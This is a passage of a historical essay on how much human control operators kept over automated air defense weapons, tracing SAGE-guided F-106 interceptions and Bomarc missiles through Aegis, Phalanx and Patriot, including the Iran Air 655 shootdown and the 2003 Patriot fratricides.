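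The stronger claim appears on the website itself, where one page states that a computer could fly the F-106 for most of a mission, with the pilot needed only for takeoff, landing or a malfunction. When MOW (2009), who runs the site's forum, opened a discussion of SAGE, a former MA-1 technician called this passage "a bit of a stretch" because the pilot still had to lock on, choose and arm the weapon, pull the trigger and control the throttle. The technician then wrote the detailed description of close control that now appears farther down the page, but the original claim is still at the top.

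The autopilot connection was also optional. In a thread that began with MOW's *Automatic Flight Control System* (2015), Lorin, who had worked on the MA-1 for eight years, explained that the commands appeared on the instruments whether or not the pilot chose the automatic mode. A pilot flying by hand could follow or ignore them. Lorin compared the automatic mode to an airliner's autopilot and said many pilots did not trust a related feature that steered the F-106 toward the runway.

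There was reason to be careful, because the first F-106s reached the Air Defense Command in May 1959 with an unfinished MA-1. One cockpit display was so unreliable that crews disconnected it. The power supply was so unpredictable that from March 1960 the command allowed pilots to fly on instruments only if the clouds were above 5,000 feet and visibility was at least five miles. This was a severe limit for an aircraft meant to find bombers in any weather. By then the command wanted 63 changes to the MA-1.

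The computer played a larger part in firing than the pilot's defenders sometimes allow. Once the pilot had locked the radar onto the target, the aircraft disregarded the data link, and the MA-1 ran the attack and the firing sequence. According to Lorin, pulling the trigger in most modes meant only "OK to fire when ready", and the computer then released the weapon when the aircraft reached the right position. In a manual mode, and in one for jettisoning missiles in an emergency, the weapon left as soon as the pilot pulled the trigger. A museum therefore has some grounds for saying that the MA-1 fired the missiles, as pilots do for saying that they fired them. But a human was still in the loop, because nothing left the aircraft unless a person had pulled the trigger, even when the computer chose the moment of release.

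Speed was a practical reason to let it do so. Mark Foxwell, an F-106 pilot and the last commander of the Air Force's Interceptor Weapons School, describes in *Flight Controls, MA-1, SAGE* practice attacks in which the two aircraft approached each other at more than 3.5 times the speed of sound, or about two-thirds of a mile per second at high altitude. His pilots had only a few seconds between locking on and launching.

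Foxwell's account also shows how much skill it could take to find the target. The F-106 carried an infrared sensor that could detect the heat of a fast, high-flying target as far as 180 miles away, long before the radar could, and the pilot could then point the radar in the same direction. Low-flying targets were harder to find because the radar often lost them among echoes from the ground. Foxwell taught students to descend until the heat source was level with them, climb 1,000 feet, and wait until it was 20 degrees below them. The target was then about half a mile ahead, within missile range, and they fired without having seen it by eye or on radar. Commands from the ground could not have replaced this skill, because SAGE's radars had the most trouble with low-flying targets.

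The most powerful weapon the F-106 could carry, the Genie, needed further permission. It was an unguided nuclear rocket meant to destroy several bombers at once. Odle belonged to a team that authenticated orders from higher headquarters before nuclear-armed aircraft took off and again before they could use the weapons. The codes were kept in a safe with two combinations, and nobody on the team knew both. The data link did not replace these human approvals, and the pilot could fire a nuclear weapon only after they had been given.

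### Back to voice

In its first months of service, the data link failed more often than it worked. According to McMullen, only 32 percent of data link sorties succeeded in January 1959 in the 26th Air Division, the first to operate with SAGE. By April it was 68 percent. McMullen does not define success, so the numbers are best read as a trend. Controllers in the division often had to go back to reading out headings. In May, General Atkinson told General LeMay that an interceptor with a broken data link still counted as ready for combat, at least until engineers had had time to improve the equipment. He could say this because pilots and controllers still knew how to work by voice.

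The Air Force deliberately kept that skill alive. At Duluth, years later, Odle's crew had to complete a certain number of interceptions by voice every month. A controller could arrange one by leaving out the words "follow dolly". The requirement was easy to meet, and it kept the crews from gradually losing the ability to work without automatic steering.

Another pilot, Bruce Gordon, replied to Latta that the SAGE computer once failed during an inspection, when he was about 20 miles from a low-flying target. The controller could do nothing more and told him to break off. Gordon said "Judy", found the target near where the circle on his screen had shown it, and completed the attack. He could continue without the computer because the remaining tasks had always been the pilot's.

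Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes Sky Shield, a series of exercises that tested the whole system on a larger scale. The United States and Canada grounded nearly all civilian aircraft for them. On September 10, 1960, about 360 interceptors flew 1,129 sorties against 310 American bombers simulating a Soviet raid. The second exercise, on October 14, 1961, lasted 12 hours and involved about 50 percent more sorties. At McGuire, controllers used light guns to label aircraft on 106 screens. Eight British Vulcan bombers joined the attackers, flying at 56,000 feet, and the defenders found only the first.

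The results stayed secret until 1997. Nearly half of the low-altitude flights had escaped detection. Forty percent of the aircraft that the defenders detected then evaded the tracking radars by changing altitude or the shape or size of their formation. SAGE tracked the attackers for less than a third of the distance they flew within radar range. The defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers.

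Automatic steering couldn't help with this, because the computer needed a track before it could send anyone a heading. Chaff was the simplest countermeasure and one of the most effective. When bombers dropped it, the computer's tracking became so poor that crews had to follow aircraft by hand, doing a job SAGE had taken over from people under the worst conditions for it. This took so long that the bombers were well past their weapon release point before the defenders had a clear picture. Defenders could also lose a track because of bad timing, as in the 1964 test at Luke Air Force Base.

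These figures call for some caution. General Laurence Kuter, who commanded the defense, said that safety rules and the absence of simulated battle damage had distorted many of the results, and that he had not meant the exercise as a contest. The bomber crews did not feel invulnerable. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, argues that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the bombers' tactics, and that the Strategic Air Command responded by flying low and singly and by canceling plans for new high-altitude bombers. The defenders could evidently threaten a formation at high altitude, the kind of attack they had prepared for. Odle reports that crews in a later exercise at Duluth were told they had stopped 99 percent of the attackers, but does not say how the figure was calculated.

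Jamming affected the interceptors as well as the ground radars. B-52 crews practiced jamming the fighters' radars and the radio channels between pilots and controllers. Replacing speech with coded signals helped against radio jamming but not radar jamming. In October 1960 the Air Force started to modify about 275 F-102As so that their radars could change frequency at random and quickly recover a broken lock. The modifications automated parts of the pilot's search because the pilot could not do them fast enough, which was also the reason for the data link.

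### After SAGE

SAGE's last centers operated until 1983, and an Air Force team scrapped the computer at Luke in February 1984. SMECC's *SAGE- Phoenix Air Defense Sector & 4629 Support Squadron* includes a note by the team's chief, who had heard that the computer was the last one in use but never saw proof. The Joint Surveillance System, in which the Air Force and the civilian aviation authority shared radars, replaced SAGE. *Searching the Skies* (Winkler and Webster, 1997), a history of the American radar program, places the new system after both SAGE and its backup system. The F-106 served as an interceptor until 1988.

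Automatic steering from the ground seems to have ended with the aircraft built for it. Lorin wrote in 2016 that modern fighters had some of the F-106's automatic features, such as holding a heading or an altitude, but not those that let a ground station steer an interception. This is one technician's recollection, and there is even less evidence about later control centers. This limited evidence suggests that American air defense went back to a person on the ground telling a pilot where to go.

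The Soviets also guided MiG-21s with a system much like SAGE, according to a former Air Force radio operator who listened to their air defenses in the mid-1960s and later posted on the F-106 forum. A change in mission is a likelier reason for the Air Force to have given up automatic steering than a wish to restore human control, which no one quoted here gives as the reason. As the fear of a mass bomber raid faded, the mission shifted to policing the borders of American airspace, where a controller may have one unknown aircraft to deal with and one or two fighters to send. The data link's advantages over speech matter much less then, and a pilot who has to look at an unknown aircraft and report back needs to talk anyway.

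Controllers in Alaska had always worked this way. They had no SAGE computer or data link and gave every heading by voice. Odle moved there after Duluth, and Odle's crews intercepted real Soviet aircraft in Alaska but not during Odle's time at the SAGE console.

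## 1953 to 1972: Bomarc, an interceptor without a pilot, and who could fire it

SAGE also steered Bomarc, a pilotless winged missile, almost 47 feet long, designed to intercept bombers after launch from shelters on the ground. The name combines Boeing, which built it, with the Michigan Aeronautical Research Center, part of the university whose tracking system had lost to MIT's. An F-106 pilot could ignore a bad heading or break off an attack, but a Bomarc in flight had no one aboard to do either. This makes it the strongest case in SAGE for the claim that people lost control of weapons to a machine.

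The Air Force thought of the missile as a kind of aircraft. Boeing's earlier project had been called Ground to Air Pilotless Aircraft, and in 1951 the Air Force gave Bomarc a fighter's designation, F-99. Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense 1944-1964* describes "heady talk" that missiles would eventually replace piloted interceptors. The command wanted 40 squadrons of 120 missiles each. But the estimated cost rose from $1.93 billion to $3.42 billion in the year to August 1956, the tests went badly, and Soviet ballistic missiles, which Bomarc could not stop, began to matter more than bombers. At the end of 1964, eight squadrons stood ready in the northeastern United States and southern Canada. The last ones closed in 1972, while the F-106, a piloted interceptor, stayed in service for another 16 years. Its survival is a difficulty for the argument that each step in automation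 leads to the next.

A weakness in the missile's automatic homing also affected who could fire it. The first plans called for a conventional explosive, which would destroy a bomber only if it went off very close, and engineers had great difficulty building a homing radar that accurate. On November 8, 1956, the Air Force agreed to use only nuclear warheads, which could destroy a bomber from farther away. Firing a Bomarc in combat would therefore mean using a nuclear weapon, and a direction center needed permission from much higher up to do so.

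### From the shelter to the target

A Bomarc lay flat in its shelter until a launch command arrived, when the roof opened and the missile swung upright. The first version, the IM-99A, had a liquid-fuel booster rocket that took two minutes to fuel. The later IM-99B had a solid-fuel booster and could launch sooner. In both versions, the booster lifted the missile until it was moving fast enough to run its two ramjets, engines that depend on forward speed to compress their air. The missile then cruised above 60,000 feet at about 2.5 times the speed of sound. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Boeing designed it to fly up to 400 miles, which fits the IM-99B. The IM-99A's range was little more than half that.

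During the cruise, SAGE tracked the missile and the target by radar and sent the missile steering commands by radio. It sent much the same commands to an F-106 on the data link, but there a pilot chose whether to connect the autopilot. When the missile was close enough, SAGE sent it a command to dive. About ten miles from the bomber, the missile's own radar, called the target seeker, took over and steered the missile the rest of the way. A proximity fuze, which senses a nearby object, was supposed to set off the warhead.

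This left people little time to correct a mistake. At cruising speed a Bomarc covered about 27 miles a minute, so it flew 100 miles in less than four minutes. The final ten miles, guided by the seeker, took about 20 seconds. An officer who learned during the cruise that the target was an airliner would have had perhaps two or three minutes to act.

### Tests under SAGE control

Before SAGE was ready, test crews guided Bomarcs with a simpler ground system called the GPA-35. SAGE took over for the first time in August 1958, when a computer in Kingston, New York, steered a missile launched from Cape Canaveral in Florida. Later tests used the direction center at Montgomery, Alabama, and a launch site on Santa Rosa Island in the Gulf of Mexico. McMullen describes these results:

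| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 1958 | Drone | The missile fell into the Atlantic about 180 miles out |
| August 15, 1958 | Slow bomber drone | Direct hit at 78 miles |
| September 24, 1958 | Supersonic drone | Missed by 12,000 feet |
| October 21, 1958 | Two slow bomber drones | One missile passed within 4 feet at 100 miles, the other hit at 159 miles |
| April 24, 1959 | Drones | One missile rose 8 feet and fell back; the other dived too early |
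| June 4, 1959 | Jet drone | Direct hit at 100 miles |
| June 24, 1959 | Two jet drones | Both missiles reached their targets, at 100 and 103 miles |

On August 7, SAGE received split radar returns and could not compute the right commands. The GPA-35 took control 153 seconds after launch, but by then the missile's own command equipment had failed. The missile stayed at 65,500 feet and did not respond to commands until it ran out of fuel. Of all the SAGE tests, this one comes closest to a literal loss of control, because neither the computer nor the people supervising it could steer the missile.

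An IBM fact sheet from 1958 nevertheless lists August 7 as the date on which the Kingston computer "undertook" the first remote-controlled interception of a drone by a Bomarc. "Undertook" may mean only that the computer attempted the interception, but the fact sheet also describes it as made at sea. IBM may also have confused this test with the direct hit eight days later. McMullen's version is more credible because it gives the missile's altitude, the time of the handover and the faults, and because the Air Defense Command, for which he wrote, had no reason to invent a failure. IBM's "first" also applies only to SAGE, since missiles under GPA-35 control had been intercepting drones since 1956, and one had passed within nine feet of its target.

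The miss on September 24 had a different cause. The drone was flying straight toward the launch site at 1.57 times the speed of sound, and SAGE received no information about it for the last 72 seconds of the missile's cruise, during which the drone moved about 20 miles. The computer had sent the missile too far to the right, and it was too late to turn it back. The Bomarc's seeker could only search from where SAGE had put it, whereas an F-106 pilot in the same situation could have started searching by radar well before the planned meeting point, or called the controller.

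The double launch in October worked much better. SAGE guided both missiles, launched 12 seconds apart, into position, and the first would have counted as an interception if its fuze had not been faulty. But the targets were converted Second World War B-17 bombers flying at 185 knots. Of the ten missiles launched in the last five months of 1958, McMullen counts only two as unqualified successes.

On April 24, 1959, SAGE probably sent the second missile wrong commands, and it was destroyed 50 miles from the launcher. The two tests in June went almost perfectly, though the fuzes may not have worked. That September, Bomarcs brought down two supersonic drones, at 125 and 140 miles. But other launches kept failing because of loose wiring, power cuts and faulty valves. Judging by 20 launches from Santa Rosa Island in 1959, only about one ready missile in ten would have left its shelter and found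 its target.

The Air Force still declared the squadron at McGuire ready on September 1, 1959. The sector's commander had "reasonable confidence" that one of its missiles could be fired and guided to a target. In mid-December the squadron still had only one missile ready to fire. By October 1962, after 206 test launches over ten years, a Bomarc usually took off when ordered to, but had only about an even chance of completing the interception. Most of these failures were problems of reliability, so they are little evidence of who was in control.

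### Changing the order after launch

People could sometimes redirect a Bomarc in flight. On May 27, 1960, testers launched one at a jet drone flying at 30,000 feet. When the missile was 75 miles out, they tried to switch it to a supersonic drone at 19,000 feet. SAGE rejected the change because the missile could no longer reach the second drone, and the missile intercepted the first. Six days later they tried again, making the switch at 65 miles, and the missile intercepted the new target at 121 miles.

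These tests show that crews could sometimes change a missile's target after launch. When they couldn't, the original attack continued, which would have been the worst outcome for an officer who had just recognized the target as an airliner. Redirecting a missile also requires somewhere else to send it, and McMullen reports no test in which a crew simply called off an attack.

It is less clear whether a crew could have destroyed a combat missile on command. Testers often blew up missiles that had strayed or malfunctioned. On March 6, 1959, they destroyed one as it crossed the boundary of the test range, after faulty prelaunch instructions from the GPA-35 had put it on the wrong heading. But test missiles needed destruct equipment to protect people near the range, so its use there does not prove that the missiles at McGuire had it. In principle, a direction center might also have withheld the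 order to dive and left the missile cruising until its fuel ran out, as happened by accident on August 7, 1958. That would have required a working radio link and someone to act before the seeker took over.

The IM-99A had an automatic safeguard that destroyed an armed missile if it came down too low, to protect people and buildings on the ground. In a test on June 24, 1960, the safeguard went off between 10,000 and 12,000 feet, when the missile was within 2,000 feet of a descending drone. Engineers had decided long before the flight that protecting the ground took priority over completing the interception.

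The seeker makes it harder to separate choosing a target from steering toward it. A person selected a track on a screen, but the seeker had to find a physical object in the sky. If several aircraft were close together, its choice determined which one the missile attacked. A steering error in the last seconds could therefore change the target, with no pilot to notice the mistake. In February 1959, a seeker locked onto several things other than its target, and the missile had to be destroyed. On June 9, 1960, testers checked whether a missile could pick the right aircraft by flying two jet drones 12,000 feet apart in both height and distance, and it correctly intercepted the one in front.

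Plans for the IM-99B went further. An Air Force report of December 1958 describes a mode called "Pattern Patrol", in which crews would launch several missiles side by side, with their seekers searching, into an area where they suspected bombers but had no definite tracks, so no officer could have picked out an individual aircraft. A missile used this way would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definitions. The mode may never have gone beyond the design, since the IM-99B tests that McMullen describes either targeted a particular drone or had no target. Even so, the plan is better evidence than the F-106's autopilot that the Air Force was willing to let a machine choose what to attack.

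### The fire button and the line to the shelter

In ordinary use, people chose the target and ordered the launch. A 1960s IBM television commercial shows the sequence. An officer picks out a blip with the light gun, the crew asks for an intercept point, and an X appears where a Bomarc would meet the target if fired at once. Then "the officer in charge makes the final decision", someone calls out "Fire!", and the computer begins steering. Test results contradict the announcer's claim that "there is no escape" for the target, but the order of events matches what SAGE's engineers described.

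The Senior Director's console had the fire button and a key. The Senior Director sat on a raised platform in the middle of the weapons room and was responsible for everything that happened there, according to a veteran's recollections published by the Computer History Museum (2022). This does not quite match Les Earnest's account at the 1998 lecture, in which an Intercept Director launched the missile. Perhaps the Senior Director's key or button enabled a launch that a junior officer then carried out, or perhaps the procedure changed. Either way, officers in the direction center had to act before a missile took off.

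IBM used both the button and the officers in its publicity. The Computer History Museum's *SAGE Display Consoles* includes a photograph of a direction center with a caption by IBM. In the caption, IBM announced that "push button warfare is here today" and said that operators could make tactical decisions and assign weapons to hostile aircraft. A button makes an attack quick to order, but it does not determine how carefully people choose the target beforehand.

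The launch command traveled to the missile site by telephone line. According to *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (Earnest 1989), the shelter then opened and the missile rose into launch position, but it aborted unless it had also received a complete set of initial guidance commands. Earnest doesn't mention the site crew having to approve the launch. Their influence came earlier, when they inspected, repaired and fueled the missiles.

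Earnest's job included convincing a government board that the IM-99B could safely carry nuclear warheads. He had to show that equipment faults were extremely unlikely to launch a missile on any given day, and that "one berserk person" could not launch one alone. The second requirement is a rule about human control, since it means a launch takes at least two people. The first addresses the danger that a fault could make a machine act without a person's approval, which tends to be overlooked in talk of a "human in the loop."

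Earnest's team found two such faults. Boeing had built a test mode that sent practice launch commands to the missiles while blocking their movement. If a technician switched from "test" back to "operate" without resetting each missile, every missile that had been tested would rise and launch. Boeing fixed this soon after the team reported it.

The second fault involved the telephone lines. Each site had two lines on different routes, and its equipment switched to the second if the first failed. If both failed, the equipment stayed connected to a dead line, amplified the noise on it, and read the noise as random ones and zeros. Earnest's team calculated that the noise would match a fire command after a little over two minutes on average. The missile would rise but almost certainly abort for lack of guidance commands.

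The protection came from the length of the full message. A random bit has a one-in-two chance of being right, so each extra bit that must match roughly doubles the average wait. If the guidance commands added only 30 bits to a message that noise could imitate in two minutes, the average wait would grow to about 4,000 years. The 30 bits are illustrative, since Earnest does not give the real length. Once a missile had risen, the remaining commands had only a short time to arrive.

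Earnest recalled that a couple of weeks after his report, both telephone lines failed at a Bomarc site in Maryland, and a missile rose and then aborted. The Air Force had no Bomarc squadron in Maryland, so he probably misremembered the place after 30 years. But McMullen describes a very similar failure on July 29, 1959, when two of three missiles on Santa Rosa Island rose with six seconds left in the countdown. Noise from a faulty part in a microwave relay station had produced a false command. The testers canceled the launch, and the fix was to replace the part. To fix the telephone line problem, engineers made the equipment disconnect when both lines were bad.

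Careful launch procedures could not prevent every accident. On June 7, 1960, a helium tank burst in a missile at McGuire, and the fire destroyed the missile and its nuclear warhead. The warhead did not cause a nuclear explosion, but radioactive material contaminated the area around the shelter. The Air Defense Command then depressurized the helium tanks in every Bomarc until inspectors could check them, which left it with no usable Bomarcs. People could evidently still take the whole force out of service when they had time, but they could do much less about a missile already in flight.

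### Permission given in advance

A crew with a working missile and a hostile track still needed authority to use a nuclear weapon. In April 1956, President Eisenhower authorized military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against an air attack on the United States if there was no time to get a decision from the president. The authorization included defense over the sea approaches but did not permit a retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. Commanders also had to follow rules for deciding when an aircraft was hostile.

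The argument for this arrangement was that it saved time. If a bomber was flying straight toward a Bomarc site at 600 miles per hour, spending ten minutes trying to reach the president would move the interception point more than 70 miles closer to the site, and the bomber might drop its weapon first. Delegating authority also seemed safer for air defense than for a strategic attack, because the weapons would explode over or near North America and would not destroy Soviet cities.

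That last point also counts against delegation, because a mistake could set off a nuclear explosion near the people the system was protecting, or destroy an airliner. The president could not have judged in 1956 whether a particular track in 1960 was a Soviet bomber. He could only decide in what circumstances other people were allowed to make that judgment. The authorization therefore settled part of the decision in advance and left the rest to lower-ranking people who would see the evidence as it arrived.

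The same problem of authority arose with the Genie rocket carried by the piloted F-106, so Bomarc's automatic guidance was not the reason for it. The two rounds of authentication that Odle described for nuclear-armed aircraft show that the advance authorization did not leave each crew free to act alone. A pilot carrying a Genie could take off, approach the target and wait for the second permission, but a Bomarc crew had to finish all authentication before launch because the missile could not circle while someone checked.

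Removing the pilot therefore removed an opportunity to stop an attack, but people still chose the target, except perhaps in the planned patrol mode. It also split up the parts of meaningful human control. The president was responsible for the general permission but did not know the particular case. Officers in the direction center knew more, but only what the radars and the computer could show them. After launch, they could redirect the missile for a few minutes, and then had no clear way to stop it. At night or in cloud, a pilot might also have fired without seeing the aircraft, but he could break off if something seemed wrong.

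In Canada, governments added another human decision to the same machinery. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government agreed to take Bomarcs and canceled the Avro Arrow, a piloted interceptor, partly on the grounds that the missiles made it unnecessary. The Bomarcs turned out to need nuclear warheads. Diefenbaker's cabinet split over whether to accept them, and his government fell in 1963. His successor, Lester Pearson, accepted the warheads under an agreement that kept them in American custody and required both governments to authorize their use.

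This joint control gave Canada a veto over weapons on its own soil, some of which would have exploded over Canada. It also made the shortage of time worse, since two governments are harder to reach than one. The less warning a raid gave, the more the veto would depend on what the two governments had agreed beforehand.

The missiles for North Bay, Ontario, arrived in 1961, followed by those for La Macaza, Quebec. The first nuclear warheads became operational at North Bay on December 31, 1963. For about two years, a SAGE computer could guide Canada's Bomarcs to a bomber, but the missiles had no warheads because the Canadian government had not decided whether to allow them.

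## 1980 to 2026: air defense weapons that can fire without an operator's order

In SAGE, officers decided which aircraft were hostile and committed weapons to them. Several later air defense weapons can do both tasks and then fire, if their crews switch them to an automatic mode. The crew then supervises, and the weapon attacks unless someone stops it.

Missiles were the main reason militaries adopted air defense weapons that can fire without an operator's order. A jet bomber 200 miles from Boston gave a SAGE crew about 20 minutes. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet missiles that flew low over the water, and the US Navy wanted a defense that could react much faster. It got Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that entered service in 1980. Bode and Watts put the reach of such close-in weapons at around 15 kilometers. A missile flying just below the speed of sound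 covers that distance in about 50 seconds, and one flying at twice the speed of sound takes about 22. SAGE's procedure required handovers between rooms and officers, which would take too long against either missile.

The threat of ballistic missiles also pushed designers toward automation. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Safeguard, the first American ballistic missile defense to enter service, as nearly autonomous. Once someone gave the go-ahead, "the computer fought the air battle." Hawley is an Army psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on air defense, mostly Patriot, which inherited part of Safeguard's software.

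### Who sets the switch, and how long an operator has

Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot is the Army's main air and missile defense system. Each Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Eighteen countries operate Patriot, according to *Patriot*, a profile of the weapon by the Washington think tank CSIS. Like Phalanx, both systems can run with a person approving each attack, or attack without approval while a person supervises.

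| Weapon | With human approval | In automatic mode | Who chooses the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | An operator authorizes firing | The gun detects, tracks and fires within limits that people set beforehand | The ship's crew |
| Aegis | Officers choose the target and order the launch | In certain circumstances, the system can run the engagement itself | The ship's crew, under the captain |
| Patriot | The system cannot fire until an operator authorizes it | The system fires unless an operator stops it | The crew, under Army guidance and commanders' orders |

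A weapon's reaction time is the time it takes to engage a target after detecting it. An operator who wants to stop the weapon from firing may have no longer than that to notice the target, judge it and press a button. Bode and Watts found a reaction time of about six seconds for the Goalkeeper, the Crotale and three other close-in weapons of the same class as Phalanx, and nine to ten seconds for Russia's long-range S-400. Patriot operators have somewhat longer because they can also abort a missile in flight. On an Aegis ship, the time depends mostly on how far away the radar picks up the target.

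The crew may not have time to object, so much of the human control comes from limits set beforehand, which only help in situations that someone foresaw. For example, if a gun may fire only at fast objects heading for the ship, most airliners are safe from it even if the operator isn't paying attention.

A switch sets the mode, so a description of the weapon does not show how people use it. In 2014 a British minister told Parliament that a person had to authorize every release of weapons in British operations, including by Phalanx. That can be true even though Phalanx can fire on its own. The switch also lets a crew move within seconds from authorizing each firing (in the loop) to supervising a gun that fires on its own (on the loop), with no change to the equipment and no public decision.

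### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the attack himself after his crew misread what the system showed.

The Navy had reason to fear waiting too long to fire. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate *Stark* watched an Iraqi fighter for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. The fighter then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Afterward the Navy loosened its rules for using force in the Gulf and expected captains to act aggressively if they genuinely believed their ship was under threat.

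The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 a.m. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter flying straight at them at about 450 knots. They sent radio warnings and got no answer, probably because the pilot was not listening on those channels. Rogers decided to fire at 10:51. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 30 nautical miles in those four minutes.

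The crew's worst mistake was telling Rogers that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when Aegis correctly showed it climbing. A change of track number may have caused the error. The *Vincennes* had first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, tracked it as 4131. Aegis automatically adopted 4131 for both ships, and 4474 was reassigned to an American attack plane that was coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who still looked up 4474 would have found an aircraft that was descending. Rogers did not know about the change, and the officer in charge of air defense did not check the display.

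Pentagon investigators concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". The system could not determine the type of aircraft it was tracking, so identification depended on human judgment. The investigators blamed the short time for the decision and thought combat stress had probably contributed significantly. Aegis's long-range radar was supposed to give the crew more time to judge, but they noted that it was of little help so close to an airfield.

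The *Sides* did not have Aegis, but a data link gave its officers the same tracking information the *Vincennes* had. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter, and his specialists recognized its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* launched. The information was therefore good enough to support the right decision. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, so this does not show that its crew would have done better in Rogers's position.

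Some analysts consider Flight 655 a case of too little trust in a machine, since the crew disregarded a correct display. Bode and Watts instead blame the difficulty of working with such a complex system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, also examines the shootdown. A system that moves a label from one aircraft to another without alerting the operator makes it easy to confuse the two, even if every number on the screen is right. The Navy evidently accepted some of this criticism, because it paid for seven years of research and changed the Aegis displays.

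Work on the *Vincennes* was divided much as it had been in SAGE. The computer tracked the aircraft, and people identified it and decided to use a weapon against it, but they did not understand the situation well enough to make that decision properly.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot's automatic mode used rules for engaging targets that the contractor had adapted from Safeguard, an engineer told Hawley. Safeguard was built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners and few friendly aircraft. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more often ambiguous. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the rules too "brittle" for ordinary aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual situations. When the Army put Patriot into service in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

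That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for operators to manage each step and crews switched to automatic. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself". In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode and tried to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, but they did not take his advice. Over the following years, the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

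In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself against such missiles. Hawley does not make clear whether the Patriot crew approved the shot or only failed to stop it.

Commanders then wanted another check before any launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. A few days later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an attack. But he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic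 mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

The missile flew toward a target that did not exist. Near the expected meeting point, its own radar seeker switched on and detected a US Navy F-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot. No one had chosen the F-18 as a target, and the officer whose order triggered the 2003 launch did not know that it would fire a missile. Bomarc's seeker had also made it possible, in the 1950s, for a missile to hit an aircraft that no one had chosen.

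An Army board recommended reprimanding him because it believed the crew had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to trust the system. The board itself criticized the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. The Army Research Laboratory's review, which Hawley worked on, found that unwarranted trust in the automation was a major cause of both shootdowns.

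Two of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but these two hits show that the crews had no good reason to treat the system as infallible.

### What supervising does to operators

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defense school asked how a crew could be alert at the right time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this job and that much of the difficulty comes from the job itself.

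An operator who controls a weapon by hand has to know what is happening in order to act. Someone supervising an automatic weapon has less to do but more indicators to watch, and almost always finds nothing wrong. Long quiet periods make it hard to stay alert, and every day without an error makes checking seem less necessary. If something does go wrong, the supervisor has to work out what the system is doing before deciding whether to stop it. This takes longest in unfamiliar situations, when the system is also most likely to be wrong.

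Over months, supervisors also lose the skills they need to take over. The controllers at SAGE's Duluth center kept theirs by directing interceptions by voice every month. Hawley doubts that simulator sessions solve the problem for Patriot, because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a person has to intervene. He also rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for training. A supervisor has to know the system well enough to recognize when its rules do not fit the situation, which can take more expertise than operating it by hand.

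Hawley concludes that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined it, and in his experience people thought "a warm body" at the control station was enough. An army can therefore keep an operator at every console and still lose most of the control the operator is supposed to provide.

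He would keep automatic modes, because an attack by many ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and a crew that distrusted the system too much could also fail. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust a system and to train on hard cases. He also wants developers to test how people work with it while the design can still change.

During the 2003 invasion, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to order a weapon fired, even in self-defense. Every shot then needed permission from an Air Force controller. Getting permission took too long to stop most ballistic missiles, and Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army also added checks to its chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and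 it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Tests of new software still produced similar errors.

### The argument from precedent

Bode and Watts think such cases belong to a larger pattern. Of the 28 systems they studied, 11 are close-in weapons, 11 defend wider areas and 6 defend against ballistic missiles. At least 60 states have operated these systems. Bode and Watts recorded how upgrades had changed each system's automated functions. They also looked for its reaction time and the number of targets it could track at once, as rough indicators of how much room remained for human control.

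In Bode and Watts's account, each upgrade gives the machine a little more of the work and leaves the operator with less. Armed forces come to consider the smaller role appropriate, though nobody has openly argued for it. Bode and Watts call this shared understanding of acceptable behavior a norm. By the time governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, decades of air defense had therefore already lowered the standard they were debating. Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. They want a treaty that requires operators to understand the system and the situation and to be able to question the machine's choice of target.

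Bode and Watts's catalogue clearly shows that many modern air defenses can run automatically. It is weaker evidence of how crews use them, because it relies heavily on manufacturers' marketing, official fact sheets and news reports. Bode and Watts acknowledge this and call their entries indicative. They point out that companies exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down at the United Nations, and that rules of engagement are mostly secret. A weapon may also have an automatic mode that its crew rarely uses. Patriot had one in 1985, for example, but Army guidance at the time told crews to leave it off.

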